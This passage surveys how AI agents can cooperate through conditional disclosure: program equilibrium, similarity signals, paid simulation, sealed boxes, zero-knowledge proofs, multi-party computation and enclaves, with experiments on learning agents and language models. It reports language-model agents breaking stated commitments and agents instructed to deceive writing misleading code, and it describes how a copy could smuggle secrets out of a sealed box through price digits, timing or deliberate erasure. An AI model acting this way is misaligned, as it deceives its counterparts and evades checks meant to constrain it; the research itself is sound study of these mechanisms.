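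Suppose two copies of DUPOC meet with behavioural signals and T = 1. Based on the outcomes that Duclaux and colleagues report, each copy assigns a probability of about 67 per cent to its opponent being DUPOC, 9 per cent each to TitForTatBot, OBot and CUPOD, 3 per cent to DefectBot, and 2 per cent to the other three programs together. DUPOC cooperates with itself, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot, which have a combined probability of about 77 per cent. The copies therefore cooperate if their caution parameter is 0.7 and defect if it is 0.8, even though each would cooperate if it were certain that the other was DUPOC.

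To compare the two kinds of signal, Duclaux and colleagues measure the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes:

t = 1 − H(B|S) / log₂ N.

Here N is the number of programs, B is the opponent's program, S is a signal drawn from the belief, and H(B|S) is the remaining uncertainty about B given S, in bits. Eight equally likely programs give 3 bits of uncertainty, so a transparency level of 0.5 removes 1.5 bits. The table gives the lowest transparency level, in steps of 0.01, at which each kind of equilibrium appeared.

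| Caution parameter | Full cooperation, behavioural signals | Full cooperation, syntactic signals | Cooperation with probability 11/18, behavioural signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

More cautious programs need more transparency, and programs that require certainty need full transparency. Once full cooperation became an equilibrium, it remained one at every higher level of transparency, and every simulated population reached it. Full cooperation needs less transparency with syntactic signals when the caution parameter is 0.7 or lower, but less with behavioural signals when it is 0.8 or 0.9. So it matters which programs the signal makes hard to tell apart, as well as how much information it gives.

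Below the threshold for full cooperation, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection. The exceptions occurred with behavioural signals, in three narrow ranges: at a transparency of 0.03 with caution 0.7, from 0.13 to 0.15 with caution 0.8, and from 0.34 to 0.37 with caution 0.9. These populations kept cycling among CUPOD, DUPOC, EBot and TitForTatBot, and both players cooperated in about a fifth of encounters. With caution 0.9, slightly more transparency ended this partial cooperation, and cooperation did not return until transparency reached 0.66. Duclaux and colleagues leave open whether more transparency can be shown to help under some general ordering of transparency maps.

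The threshold pattern also depends on an unsolved problem in logic. To prove that DBot or EBot will cooperate with it, DUPOC may have to prove that one of its own proof searches would fail. Nobody knows whether a proof of that failure always fits within the search's length limit. The results above assume that it doesn't. If it does, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but there is no longer a single threshold. With more cautious programs, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency and then disappear as transparency rises.

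The choice of programs matters even more. The formula for t treats the signal as a single draw from the belief, but a program receives the full set of probabilities. The eight programs differ in both behavior and code, so each produces a different belief at any transparency above zero. A program that had the map built in could identify its opponent exactly. If the set included a program that cooperated only when it received the belief that a copy of itself produces, full cooperation would be an equilibrium even at a transparency of 0.01. The thresholds in the table therefore describe agents that weigh probabilities as these eight do, and other agents could achieve more with the same signals.

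Duclaux and colleagues tested other sets of programs only under full transparency. Sets of seven, ten and twelve programs had the same three levels of cooperation in equilibrium. The set of ten added two "troll" programs, one of which cooperates with every program except DUPOC. In that set, 97.5 per cent of populations reached full cooperation. A small, hand-picked library can show that a pattern is possible and provide counterexamples to the idea that more transparency always helps. It does not establish how common the pattern would be among agents that people build, or whether someone could write a program that breaks it.

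When agents have private types, identifying an agent's program could also reveal its type. If sellers with a value of 0 submitted different code from sellers with a value of 80, a buyer's program could infer a seller's value by recognising the code. DiGiovanni and Clifton's equilibrium avoids this because every type submits the same device. A map for such a game could therefore make the device fully visible without revealing anything about the type, provided that the type is stored elsewhere.

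### Seeing only how similar the other agent is

Agents may be able to cooperate with far less information than a belief about every possible program. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues let each agent see a single number that measures how much the two agents' policies differ. The number might come from a mediator, or from evidence that the same code base produced both policies.

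Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma submits a threshold to its agent. Each agent sees a difference equal to the gap between the two thresholds plus its own random noise, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. It cooperates if that difference is at most its player's threshold. If both thresholds are 1, the difference never exceeds 1, so both agents always cooperate.

Now suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9. Any such reduction makes its agent less similar to the other as well as less cooperative, and here the gap between them is 0.1. Its agent therefore defects when the noise exceeds 0.8, which happens 20 per cent of the time, and the other agent defects when the noise exceeds 0.9, which happens 10 per cent of the time. With the payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1, defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other does, and the other agent's defection lowers it by 3. The player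 gains 0.2 and loses 0.3, so its expected payoff falls from 2 to 1.9.

This cooperation depends on matching thresholds. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, with the noise described here, the players are in equilibrium if both choose the same threshold between 0 and 1, or if both choose thresholds of 0 or less and always defect. If both choose 0.5, for example, they are in equilibrium even though their agents cooperate only half the time.

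Their main theorem shows that a similarity signal can do as much as full access to source code. If a pair of strategies in a two-player game gives both players at least their threat points, some measure of difference makes that pair an equilibrium. The measure needs only two values, 0 if both players have submitted the agreed policies and 1 otherwise. Each agent plays its part of the agreement if it sees a 0 and punishes if it sees a 1.

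One bit of information can therefore be enough, which supports the second half of the rule above, that the rest of a policy can stay hidden. But the bit has to carry the right information, because a signal that never changes leaves the agents in the base game. The signal must also be computed correctly, which in the proof requires recognising the agreed policies exactly. Whoever or whatever produces the signal may therefore still need access to the full policies, even though the agents reveal less to each other.

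*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses similarity differently. An agent considering a change in strategy treats that change as evidence that similar agents would change theirs in the same way. If the similarity is 0, the symmetric equilibria are the ordinary Nash equilibria. If the agents are exact copies, they must play whichever shared strategy is best for all of them. Agents must treat their own choices as evidence in this way, but their policies don't have to respond to a signal.

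Oesterheld and colleagues also give a reason to prefer less transparency. With full access to code, almost any division of the gains can be an equilibrium, including some that are much worse for one or all players than the equilibria of the base game. With the earlier payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, for example, there is an equilibrium in which player 1 always cooperates and player 2 cooperates only two thirds of the time, giving player 1 about 1.33 and player 2 about 2.33.

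A natural measure of similarity rules out this unequal result. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any Pareto-optimal equilibrium gives both players the same payoff, and that no other equilibrium is better for either player. An equilibrium is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for the other. The proof assumes that the game is symmetric and that each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other does. It also assumes that the measure treats the players alike, is lowest for exact copies and carries little information when it is high. It uses the fact that a player who gets less than the other could submit a copy of the other's policy.

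This theorem does not cover a buyer and a seller, who have different actions and payoffs. It is not obvious what it would mean for their policies to be similar. A score can also leak information if an agent can obtain it repeatedly. The agent could try different policies, see which ones lower the score, and gradually work out the other's policy, including any secrets that affect the score.

### Paying to simulate the other agent

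Transparency can also be one-sided and cost money. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can pay to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do. In its example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and considers letting an AI assistant from the company Bobble manage them. If the assistant cooperates, she and Bobble each earn $25,000. If Bobble has told it to defect, Bobble takes $150,000 and Alice loses her savings. Without simulation, she expects Bobble to cheat, so she keeps her money in the bank.

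Bobble then shares enough of the code for Alice to test the assistant for 7,000 dollars. If she always paid for the test, Bobble would always cooperate, but then she could skip the test and save the fee. In the equilibrium where they do business, Alice therefore tests the assistant five times out of six and otherwise trusts it, and Bobble cheats 7 per cent of the time. Compared with no deal, Alice gains 16,250 dollars on average and Bobble gains 25,000.

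A cheaper test makes Bobble cheat less often, but it does not make Alice test more often. If the test costs c thousand dollars, Alice is indifferent between testing and blind trust when Bobble cheats c per cent of the time. At 1,000 dollars, she still tests five times out of six, and Bobble cheats 1 per cent of the time. If the test costs more than 20,000 dollars, Alice's expected gain falls below zero and she walks away.

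The main theorem on the benefits of simulation covers what Kovařík and colleagues call generalised trust games. In these games, if the player who can be simulated could publicly commit to an action, both players would do better than in any Nash equilibrium. If simulating reduces the simulating player's payoff by a small enough amount, the game has an equilibrium that is better for both players than every equilibrium without simulation. The theorem excludes certain ties between the simulating player's best replies. Alice's dealings with Bobble are an example of such a game, because their only problem is that she cannot trust the company.

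Elsewhere, the ability to simulate can hurt one or both players. In a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, it can only help the player who simulates. In a different game, it can hurt that player even if it is free and voluntary:

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays up** | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays down** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

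Without simulation, player 2 plays left because it is better for her whatever player 1 does. Player 1's best response is down, so he gets 2 and she gets 1. If player 1 can see player 2's choice in advance, player 2 can play right, knowing that he will reply with up. She then gets 2 and he gets 1. An agent that can read another's code therefore also gives the other agent a way to commit first.

Kovařík and colleagues also describe a case in which simulation leaves both players worse off. Two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. One then protects the profits with a four-letter password. The other could guess it, which pays 200 if the guess is right, but a wrong guess leads to prison and a payoff of −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, guessing is not worth the risk, so the business goes ahead. If simulation takes few resources, however, the second partner can simulate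 the first, read the password and steal the money. The first partner expects this and refuses to start the business.

Kovařík and colleagues construct a game in which the outcome is unfair to the simulating player if he never simulates and unfair to the other player if he always does. Either can refuse to play, so both benefit only when simulating reduces the simulating player's payoff, but not by so much that he never does it.

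The password shows that an agent may have a good reason to hide something it chose. The password is part of the first partner's strategy rather than a type, but hiding it does not harm a partner who intends to be honest. The password causes trouble because simulation, as Kovařík and colleagues model it, reveals the exact result of every choice, including random ones. They list this as an assumption to relax, along with the assumption that simulation is perfectly reliable. They also note that the other party might supply fake code, and that an agent may be unwilling to reveal a policy that contains trade secrets.

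*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) distinguishes simulations that predict an agent's exact move from those that reveal only the probability of each move. Suppose Bob sends a robot to play rock, paper, scissors, and the robot chooses each move with equal probability. Alice wins every time with the first kind of simulation but gains nothing from the second. If Bob instead randomly picks one of three robots, each of which can make only one move, either kind reveals the move, because Bob's random choice came before Alice simulated the robot.

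The partner with the password could have her program draw it at random only after the inspection, from a source that the simulation could not reproduce. The inspection would then show only that every password was equally likely. Country 2 cannot do the same with its type, because its weak point exists before anyone inspects its program. It would need a check that shows how the program will act without showing where the weak point is.

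## What technology could make disclosure conditional?

In the war game, country 2 has to bind country 1 to the agreement before country 1 learns anything it could use in an attack. The folk theorem assumes devices that can do this. A real system would have to meet five requirements:

- The information that an agent discloses is true.
- The commitment that an agent shows is the one that governs its actions.
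- An agent's information reaches the other side only if the other side's commitment meets the stated conditions.
- If the conditions fail, the other side learns nothing.
- Neither side can take the other's information and leave without doing its own part.

DiGiovanni and Clifton's modular design lets one agent read another's conditions for disclosure without reading its private data. The design does not show that the data are true or that the visible code is the code that runs, and it does not stop an agent from leaving once it has the other's data. They also suggest a more ambitious design, the sealed box.

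### The sealed box

In a sale, the box would work as follows:

1. The buyer's agent and the seller's agent each place a copy of themselves in the box. The copies can read each other's full code, including any private information in it, but cannot act outside the box.
2. Each copy finds the other agent's commitment device in the code and works out which action the device chooses and whether it discloses its agent's type.
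3. The copies report these results to the original agents. If both devices are the agreed ones, the report contains both values, and the agents trade at the halfway price.
4. If a copy tries to send out information that the other agent's device refused to disclose, the box erases its contents.

DiGiovanni and Clifton point out that this needs no mediator, because the agents and their copies make all the decisions. It also suits agents that cannot separate their secrets from the rest of their code, since a copy that reads a secret cannot carry it away.

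The erasure rule is hard to apply because the box has to recognise forbidden information in any form. A copy could hide the buyer's value in the last digits of a price or in the time it takes to answer. The designers could prevent this by allowing only a few fixed messages at fixed times, but the erasure itself can also reveal information. If the seller's copy deliberately breaks the rule whenever the buyer's value is above 50, the seller can tell whether it is above 50 by checking whether the box is empty. If the value is a whole number from 1 to 100, the seller can find it in seven such visits by changing the threshold each time. A safer box would load the private information only after the copies had checked each other's commitments, which requires the modular design as well.

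The box also shows only what a copy would do. Once the seller's original agent has the report, it could ignore the agreed price and ask for more. The box could prevent this by carrying out the trade itself, for example by holding the buyer's money and the title to the machine. The box cannot check whether an agent's memory is accurate either, so a seller could write a false cost into it before copying the agent.

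Finally, someone has to build a box that both sides trust. DiGiovanni and Clifton mention secure multi-party computation and privacy-preserving smart contracts as possible starting points. A smart contract is a program that runs on a shared ledger, and a privacy-preserving one hides its inputs from the public. Here, the contract would keep the original agents from seeing what their copies share.

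### Proving something about a hidden commitment

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023), first titled *Zero-Knowledge Mechanisms*, uses such proofs to let a seller commit to a price that the buyer sees only if she buys.

Suppose prices and values are whole numbers from 0 to 7. The seller chooses a price of 5, and the object is worth 2 to the buyer.

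1. Chance draws two public numbers, g and h, from a large set. Anyone can raise these numbers to a power, but nobody can feasibly work back from the result to the exponent.
2. The seller writes his price in binary, which gives 101. For each digit he picks a secret random exponent ρ and sends the buyer g^ρ if the digit is 0 or h^ρ if it is 1. All three results look random to her.
3. The buyer states her value.
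4. If the price is no higher than her value, the seller reveals the price and the exponents, and she checks them and pays. Otherwise, he proves only that the price is higher.

Here the seller must prove that his price is at least 3. A three-digit binary number is at least 3 exactly when its first or second digit is 1 and its first or third digit is 1. So the seller proves that he knows an exponent that produces the first or the second result from h, and does the same for the first or the third. A standard procedure lets him do this without showing which of the two he knows. The buyer learns that the price is at least 3, but not which number from 3 to 7 it is.

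The seller cannot change his price after step 2. To pass off a 0 as a 1, he would need an exponent that produces the same result from h as his secret exponent produces from g. With both exponents, he could calculate the power that turns g into h, which nobody can feasibly do.

Canetti and colleagues prove that similar protocols exist for any set of trading rules and any property of those rules. For example, a seller could prove that its hidden rules give the buyer no reason to lie. The guarantees rest on standard assumptions about which problems are hard for computers, and a quantum computer would break the simple version described here. Canetti and colleagues say a smartwatch could run that version, but it only has to compare two small numbers. Proving what a large neural network will do is a far bigger task.

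This is close to the check that country 2 needs. Country 1 could commit to a hidden military policy and prove that the policy never attacks the weak point, wherever it is. But the proof would not force country 1 to follow the policy. In the protocol, the buyer can detect a false price before she pays, and someone else must then punish the seller for breaking his commitment. Country 2 might not notice a breach until the attack begins.

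The example also protects only the seller's secret, because the buyer has told him her value even though there was no sale. An earlier version of the work by Canetti and colleagues included an extension that hides both sides' information. They warn that hiding the players' types without a mediator adds moves to the game, which can make threats possible.

A proof covers only the formal statement someone thought to ask for. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who sees proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds and uses little fuel, expects a forklift, and receives an elephant. The paper adds that the truth of a statement can itself be a valuable secret, since news that a problem has a solution helps rivals working on it. These objections matter more for inventions than for a price or an army's strength, where both sides know what to ask.

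### Computing with hidden values

Secure multi-party computation lets agents calculate a joint result without showing each other their inputs. One method splits every input into shares. A seller with a value of 30 could keep a random number below 100, say 81, and send the buyer 49. The two shares add up to 130, which becomes 30 when the hundreds digit is dropped. Neither share alone reveals anything about the value. The buyer splits her value in the same way. Each agent can then add the shares it holds to get a share of the total. By exchanging more messages, the agents can also multiply and compare hidden values.

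In the sale, the agents would first compute whether the buyer's value is higher than the seller's. If it is, they would also compute the price halfway between the two values, from which each could work out the other's value. If it is not, they would stop, and a buyer with a value of 60 would know only that the seller's value is at least 60. The devices in the folk theorem reveal more because they disclose both values before determining whether to trade. In the war game, the computation could return only country 2's share of the territory, so country 1 would never learn where the weak point is.

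However, a seller with a value of 30 can enter 80 instead, because multi-party computation keeps inputs secret but does not check them. Getting agents to report truthfully therefore means losing some worthwhile sales, as it does with Myerson's mediator. Multi-party computation removes the need to trust a mediator, but it does not by itself produce the efficient agreements that make conditional disclosure attractive.

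### Leaving with the result

At the end of the computation, the agents have to exchange their shares of the result. Messages travel one at a time, so one agent sees the result first and could quit before sending its own share. Standard two-party protocols are only "secure with abort", which means that if one party quits, the other may get nothing.

Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no exchange of messages can remove the problem completely. He considered two parties who toss a coin by sending each other messages over r rounds. Suppose that when both are honest, they agree on the result with a probability of at least 1/2 + ε. Then at least one of them has a way of cheating that biases the other's result by at least

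ε / (4r + 1).

If honest parties always agree, ε is 1/2, and a protocol with ten rounds allows a bias of at least 1/82, or about 1.2 percentage points. The cheat follows the protocol and then quits at a well-chosen moment, which doesn't require breaking any codes.

Cleve considers what each party would output if the other quit in a given round. Before the first message, these fallback results are independent, so if they are fair they match only half the time. By the end, they match with probability at least 1/2 + ε, so some messages must make them more likely to match. Before sending such a message, a party can check its own fallback result. If it likes the result, it sends the message and then quits. Otherwise, it quits at once. Cleve describes 4r + 1 cheating strategies, nearly all of this kind, and shows that their average bias is at least ε/(4r + 1), so at least one strategy must have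 at least that much bias.

The same limit applies to exchanging secrets. If two agents could always swap secrets fairly, they could also toss a fair coin. Each would choose a random bit and swap it for the other's, and the coin would land heads if the bits matched. If one agent quit, neither would know the other's bit, and the honest agent could toss its own coin instead. Cleve's theorem rules out such a perfectly fair coin toss, so it also rules out a method that makes every exchange fair.

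The theorem leaves room for partial solutions. *On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping* (2021) notes that Moran, Naor and Segev found a two-party protocol whose bias shrinks at the fastest rate Cleve's bound allows, so agents can make the advantage from quitting as small as they like by adding rounds. *An Almost-Optimally Fair Three-Party Coin-Flipping Protocol* (2021) reports that many interesting functions have perfectly fair protocols. Agents can also name a trusted server that steps in only if someone quits.

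Another approach is to make quitting expensive. Bentov and Kumaresan (2017), in *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols*, use what they call a claim-or-refund deposit. The receiver gets the sender's money by publishing a specified secret before a deadline, and otherwise the money goes back to the sender. A buyer and a seller could use such deposits as follows:

1. They run the multi-party computation, which gives each of them one share of the result and a way to check the other's share.
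2. The seller makes a deposit that the buyer can claim by publishing both shares.
3. The buyer makes an equal deposit that the seller can claim by publishing his share.
4. The seller publishes his share and collects the buyer's deposit.
5. The buyer can now work out the result. She publishes both shares and collects the seller's deposit, so neither has lost any money.

If the buyer stops after step 4, she knows the result and the seller does not, but he keeps her deposit and gets his own back. If she never makes a deposit, he publishes nothing.

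A deposit deters a self-interested agent if it exceeds what the agent could gain by leaving. In the variant of the war game where the attack is worth more to country 1, country 1 gains 0.05 if it learns the location, leaves, fights and attacks instead of keeping to the agreement. A deposit just above 0.05 would make it stay. Compensating a strong country 2 would take much more, because it would lose 0.1 from the war and 0.15 from the attack.

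The agents therefore have to know roughly how much a secret is worth to the side that might take it, which is difficult when that side could sell it. An agent also loses its deposit only if it quits. If country 1 finishes the protocol, learns the location and attacks a month later, it keeps its money unless the contract covers later attacks. The agents still depend on an outside party to hold the deposits. Bentov and Kumaresan describe the Bitcoin network as a way to emulate a trusted bank.

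### Agents that inspect and then forget

Agents can avoid the problem of who receives the result first by running the whole exchange on hardware that both trust. A *trusted execution environment*, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. Through *remote attestation*, the hardware signs a statement of which program it is running, and anyone can check the signature. An enclave is thus the closest existing thing to the sealed box. It can also replace the shared computer in Tennenholtz's model, which guaranteed that the code shown was the code that ran.

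Stephenson and colleagues use enclaves to solve a problem for inventors that Arrow described. An investor will not pay for an idea without seeing it, but has no need to pay after seeing it. In their model, only the inventor knows the invention's value ω, which is between 0 and 1. Working alone, the inventor can earn a fraction α₀ of this value. The investor can take whatever the inventor reveals without paying for it, so the inventor reveals nothing and gets α₀ω, and the investor gets nothing.

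In an "NDAI agreement", named after the non-disclosure agreement, each side sends an AI agent into an enclave:

1. The investor gives its agent a budget, and the inventor gives its agent the invention.
2. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the investor's agent, and they bargain over a price.
3. If both accept, the enclave releases the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor.
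4. If either declines, the enclave deletes the whole session.

The agents split the gain from the deal equally, so the price is

P = ω(1 + α₀)/2.

Suppose the invention is worth 0.8 and the inventor could earn a fifth of that, 0.16, alone. The deal adds 0.64, which the two sides split equally, so the investor pays 0.16 + 0.32 = 0.48. Stephenson and colleagues' main theorem is that if the enclave is secure enough for an invention of this value, the only equilibrium is full disclosure and a sale at this price, which both sides strictly prefer to no deal.

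The claim that there is only one equilibrium is too strong, because the inventor and the investor must both choose to use the enclave. If either stays away, the other gains nothing by using it, so both staying away is also an equilibrium. The theorem also assumes the equal split.

Stephenson and colleagues also consider agents that make mistakes. The inventor's agent rejects an offer that is too low, and a budget cap limits the investor's loss if the investor's agent offers too much. In an example where the correct price is 60 per cent of the invention's value, the investor expects a profit until the error size reaches 0.6 with the cap, compared with 0.4 without it. They set the cap equal to the invention's value, which the investor does not know in advance, so in practice the cap would have to be a rule that the agent applies after inspecting the invention.

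This method suits inventions especially well because the agents can often test them inside the enclave, for example by checking whether a compression algorithm shrinks the test files. They cannot verify a seller's costs or an army's strength this way.

### How far can agents trust an enclave?

Agents that use an enclave must trust the makers and operators of the hardware instead of each other. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) lists attacks that have extracted secrets from enclaves by measuring how long operations take, exploiting work a processor does in advance, or watching which parts of memory a program uses. Careful programming and techniques that disguise memory access reduce these leaks. Stephenson and colleagues also recommend protection against people with physical access to the machine. An owner who cannot read the enclave may still be able to unplug it or block one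 side's messages, so the final exchange needs a channel the owner does not control.

Stephenson and colleagues propose splitting a valuable invention into shares held in enclaves from several providers, so that a thief would have to break into at least a set number of them. This protects the invention in storage, but to inspect it the agents must either bring the shares together in one place or use multi-party computation. If the invention is worth more than the enclaves can protect, the inventor in the model reveals only part of it, which still leaves both sides better off than no disclosure.

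Running a language model in an enclave seems to slow it only modestly. Schlegel and Sun cite a 2024 measurement in which the protected mode of Nvidia's Hopper chips slowed performance by at most 7 per cent. Stephenson and colleagues discuss a purely mathematical alternative called indistinguishability obfuscation, which would scramble a program so that people could run it without understanding its contents. They consider it largely theoretical for now.

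An enclave is also of little use if an agent does not recognise that it is in one. A language model cannot sense its hardware and has to rely on the text it receives. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, asked ten models to act for an inventor and scored how much they disclosed, from 0 to 1. The average was 0.30 when the prompt said there was no enclave and 0.45 when it said there was one. When the models could also check an attestation, the average was 0.47 if the check passed and 0.09 if it failed. On average, a successful check added little to an unsupported claim, although its effect varied widely between models. The attestations were simulated, so the study tested the models and not the hardware.

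### What forgetting adds

People cannot forget a secret on request, so game theory usually assumes that players remember what they have learned. Schlegel and Sun study players who can commit to forget. In one of their examples, two countries each send a general to inspect the other's weapons. The generals negotiate as if they had fought the war and then forget what they saw, so neither can use it in an attack. Such an inspection would reveal the strength of country 2's army while protecting its weak point.

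Forgetting can also replace a promise about future behaviour. Schlegel and Sun take an example from Wei Dai in which a shop meets the same customer on two days. The customer's value is the same both days and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If the shop remembers the first day, it charges 0.3 that day and raises the price to 0.6 on the second if the customer bought. Customers expect this, so those with values between 0.3 and 0.6 wait until the second day, when their price is still 0.3. The shop earns 0.45 on average. If it forgets the customer overnight, it charges 0.5 on both days and earns 0.5 on average. A seller who fears that a buyer will use the value he discloses against him next month would benefit if the buyer forgot it in the same way.

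The other side has to be able to verify that the agent forgets. An agent could keep a hidden copy, and even an honest agent may fail to forget. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026), which introduces a test of whether language-model agents remove information from memory on request, warns that supposedly deleted information can still be recovered through retrieval, inference or carefully worded prompts. An enclave that wipes the whole session avoids this problem because the agent does not have to pick out what to forget. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) gives a medical use for such a design, in which people might share their health records with an AI system that looks for blood donors if it deleted what it learned about everyone it judged unsuitable.

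### Evidence from outside

The table compares the methods with the five requirements:

| | Modular code | Zero-knowledge proof | Multi-party computation with deposits | Enclave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Information is true** | No | No | No | Only if agents can test it inside |
| **Shown commitment governs actions** | No | Breaches become visible | For the computation only | For actions taken inside |
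| **Release depends on the other's commitment** | If the visible code runs | Only with further design | Yes | Yes |
| **Refusal reveals nothing** | If the module stays closed | Reveals that the proved statement is true | Reveals what "no deal" implies | Reveals what "no deal" implies, if the hardware is secure |
| **Neither side can take and leave** | No | No | Leaving costs the deposit | If the hardware is secure and its owner cannot block messages |

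Cryptography can prove that a seller's number matches the one he committed to earlier, but not that it is what his machine is worth to him. The agents need outside evidence for that, such as the inspectors provide in the war game. An auditor could sign a statement of the seller's costs, and an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof could verify the signature without showing the accounts to the buyer. Both sides would then have to trust the auditor, who might be mistaken or take a bribe.

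Gathering evidence can also expose the secret the agents want to protect, as the inspection in the war game does. Human inspectors will remember what they saw, but software could analyse the inspection data inside an enclave and report only the army's strength. Country 2 might still fool the sensors with borrowed tanks.

For some private information, such as how much a buyer wants an object, there may be no outside evidence. An enclave could show that the buyer's agent has instructions to pay up to 60 dollars and will follow them. But a buyer who would pay 100 dollars can give her agent a limit of 60 to get a better price. The agent discloses its instructions truthfully, but the incentive to misrepresent has moved from the agent to the buyer.

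## What have experiments with learning agents and language models tested?

Conditional disclosure requires agents to keep binding commitments, read one another's commitments and control who learns their private information. Researchers have tested these abilities in language models and in reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Most experiments test only one of these abilities.

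### Making and keeping commitments

Language models often break their word when nothing binds them. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measures how often agents in repeated games break the commitments they have stated. Each group contained agents built on a single model. These are average rates over ten rounds:

| Game | GPT | Claude | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's dilemma (splitting a restaurant bill) | 97% | 27% | 98% |
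| El Farol (going to a bar that may be crowded) | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the commons | 74% | 54% | 10% |
| Volunteer's dilemma | 29% | 62% | 66% |

No model was reliable in every game, so a model's record in one game is a poor predictor of its behaviour in another. Behaviour also changed between rounds. In a game where players pay into a common pot, the GPT agents broke 97 per cent of their commitments in the first round and 5 per cent in the last, but agents that meet only once have no later rounds in which to improve.

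Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, make commitments binding by having the environment enforce them. They object that the conditional commitments of Kalai, Forges, and DiGiovanni and Clifton require agents to reveal their commitment strategies or source code, which may be impractical. They add that such commitments refer to one another and may be infinitely long. In their own method, each round has three stages:

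1. Each agent publicly proposes an action for itself.
2. Each agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to them.
3. If all agents commit, the environment carries out the proposals. Otherwise, each agent acts as it likes.

An agent reveals what it would do now, but not how it would respond in other situations. The agents learn what to propose and when to commit, taking into account how a proposal affects the others' willingness to commit. In one version they can use the other agents' actual policies during training, and in another they have to estimate those policies.

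In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both versions learned to propose cooperation and commit to it. A mediator trained to maximise the total payoff came second. Agents that learned independently ended up defecting, as did agents that could offer each other payments. These results are averages over ten runs. In a public goods game with up to ten players, agents accepted more than 99 per cent of joint proposals when their training penalised proposals that left anyone worse off than they would be acting alone. Zhu and colleagues call this penalty an incentive-compatible constraint, although it concerns agents' willingness to take part rather than their honesty about their types.

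Another game shows the value of longer commitments. In each round, one player can give up 1 so that the other gains 2. No single round offers a deal that benefits both, but if the players take turns giving, each gains 1 every two rounds. The agents learned to take turns once they could commit to several rounds at a time.

The experiments show that agents can learn to use a conditional commitment when someone else enforces it. But the method still requires trust, because agents can keep their code private only if the environment guarantees that they will do what they proposed. The objection about infinite length doesn't apply to DiGiovanni and Clifton's abstract devices, which recognise one another by label.

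The agents in these experiments have no private types, and the method would not keep that information private if they did. For example, a seller who proposes a price reveals something about his value before the buyer has committed to anything, so she could reject the proposal and use what she has learned.

### Reading and answering another agent's policy

In 2013, programmers held a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament in which each program received its opponent's source code. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing the code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. A later tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead.

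In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, Hutter (2020) tested whether agents could learn to use such transparency. Two learners repeatedly played a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and each could predict how the other would act against it. Like ε-GroundedFairBot, the simulation-based program described earlier, each learner sometimes had to act without a prediction, on average at least once in a thousand times. Each received 30 for mutual cooperation and 10 for mutual defection.

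Learners that treated their opponent as fixed always ended up defecting. Hutter also tested opponent-aware learners, which account for how their own policy will change what the opponent learns. With a suitable setting, these learners cooperated almost every time after 1,000 learning steps and earned close to 30 each. Their policies resembled ε-GroundedFairBot. Ordinary learners that started near that program cooperated at first, but their cooperation began to decline after a few hundred steps. With such a partner, an agent earns slightly more by cooperating without checking, and once it stops checking, its partner can gain by defecting.

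The same learners did much worse in the game of chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve. If both swerve, they get 30 each, and if both go straight, they lose 30 each. If only one swerves, that driver gets nothing and the other gets 40. A learner that assumed its opponent would adapt in larger steps could push the opponent into swerving, and earned 33 on average while the opponent earned 10. With simplified versions of the algorithms, two such learners could both end up going straight. Transparency made cooperation possible but did not determine which of several equilibria the agents would reach.

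Language models can read programs directly. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether they could predict the behaviour of 239 programs written for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The models had to say whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string. Step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of a smaller model, Mistral Small, from 40 to 80 per cent.

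These models are from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably score higher. The test is also easier than the task in program equilibrium, where an agent must read another program and predict how it will respond after reading the agent's own program. The models were less accurate on programs that use randomness, as ε-GroundedFairBot and SIRBot do.

In a second experiment, two agents built on the language model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair met ten times, and their programs played ten rounds each time. An agent could read its opponent's previous program before writing its own, and each program received the other's current code when it ran. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents sometimes wrote code meant to mislead, but they did not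 substantially outperform their opponents. Honest agents lost a moderate amount to the other two types.

The programs used each other's code most at the first meeting and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and relied on the history of play, much like tit for tat. Programs can punish defection over ten rounds without reading any code, so it is hard to tell how much the open code contributed, and a one-shot game would test this better.

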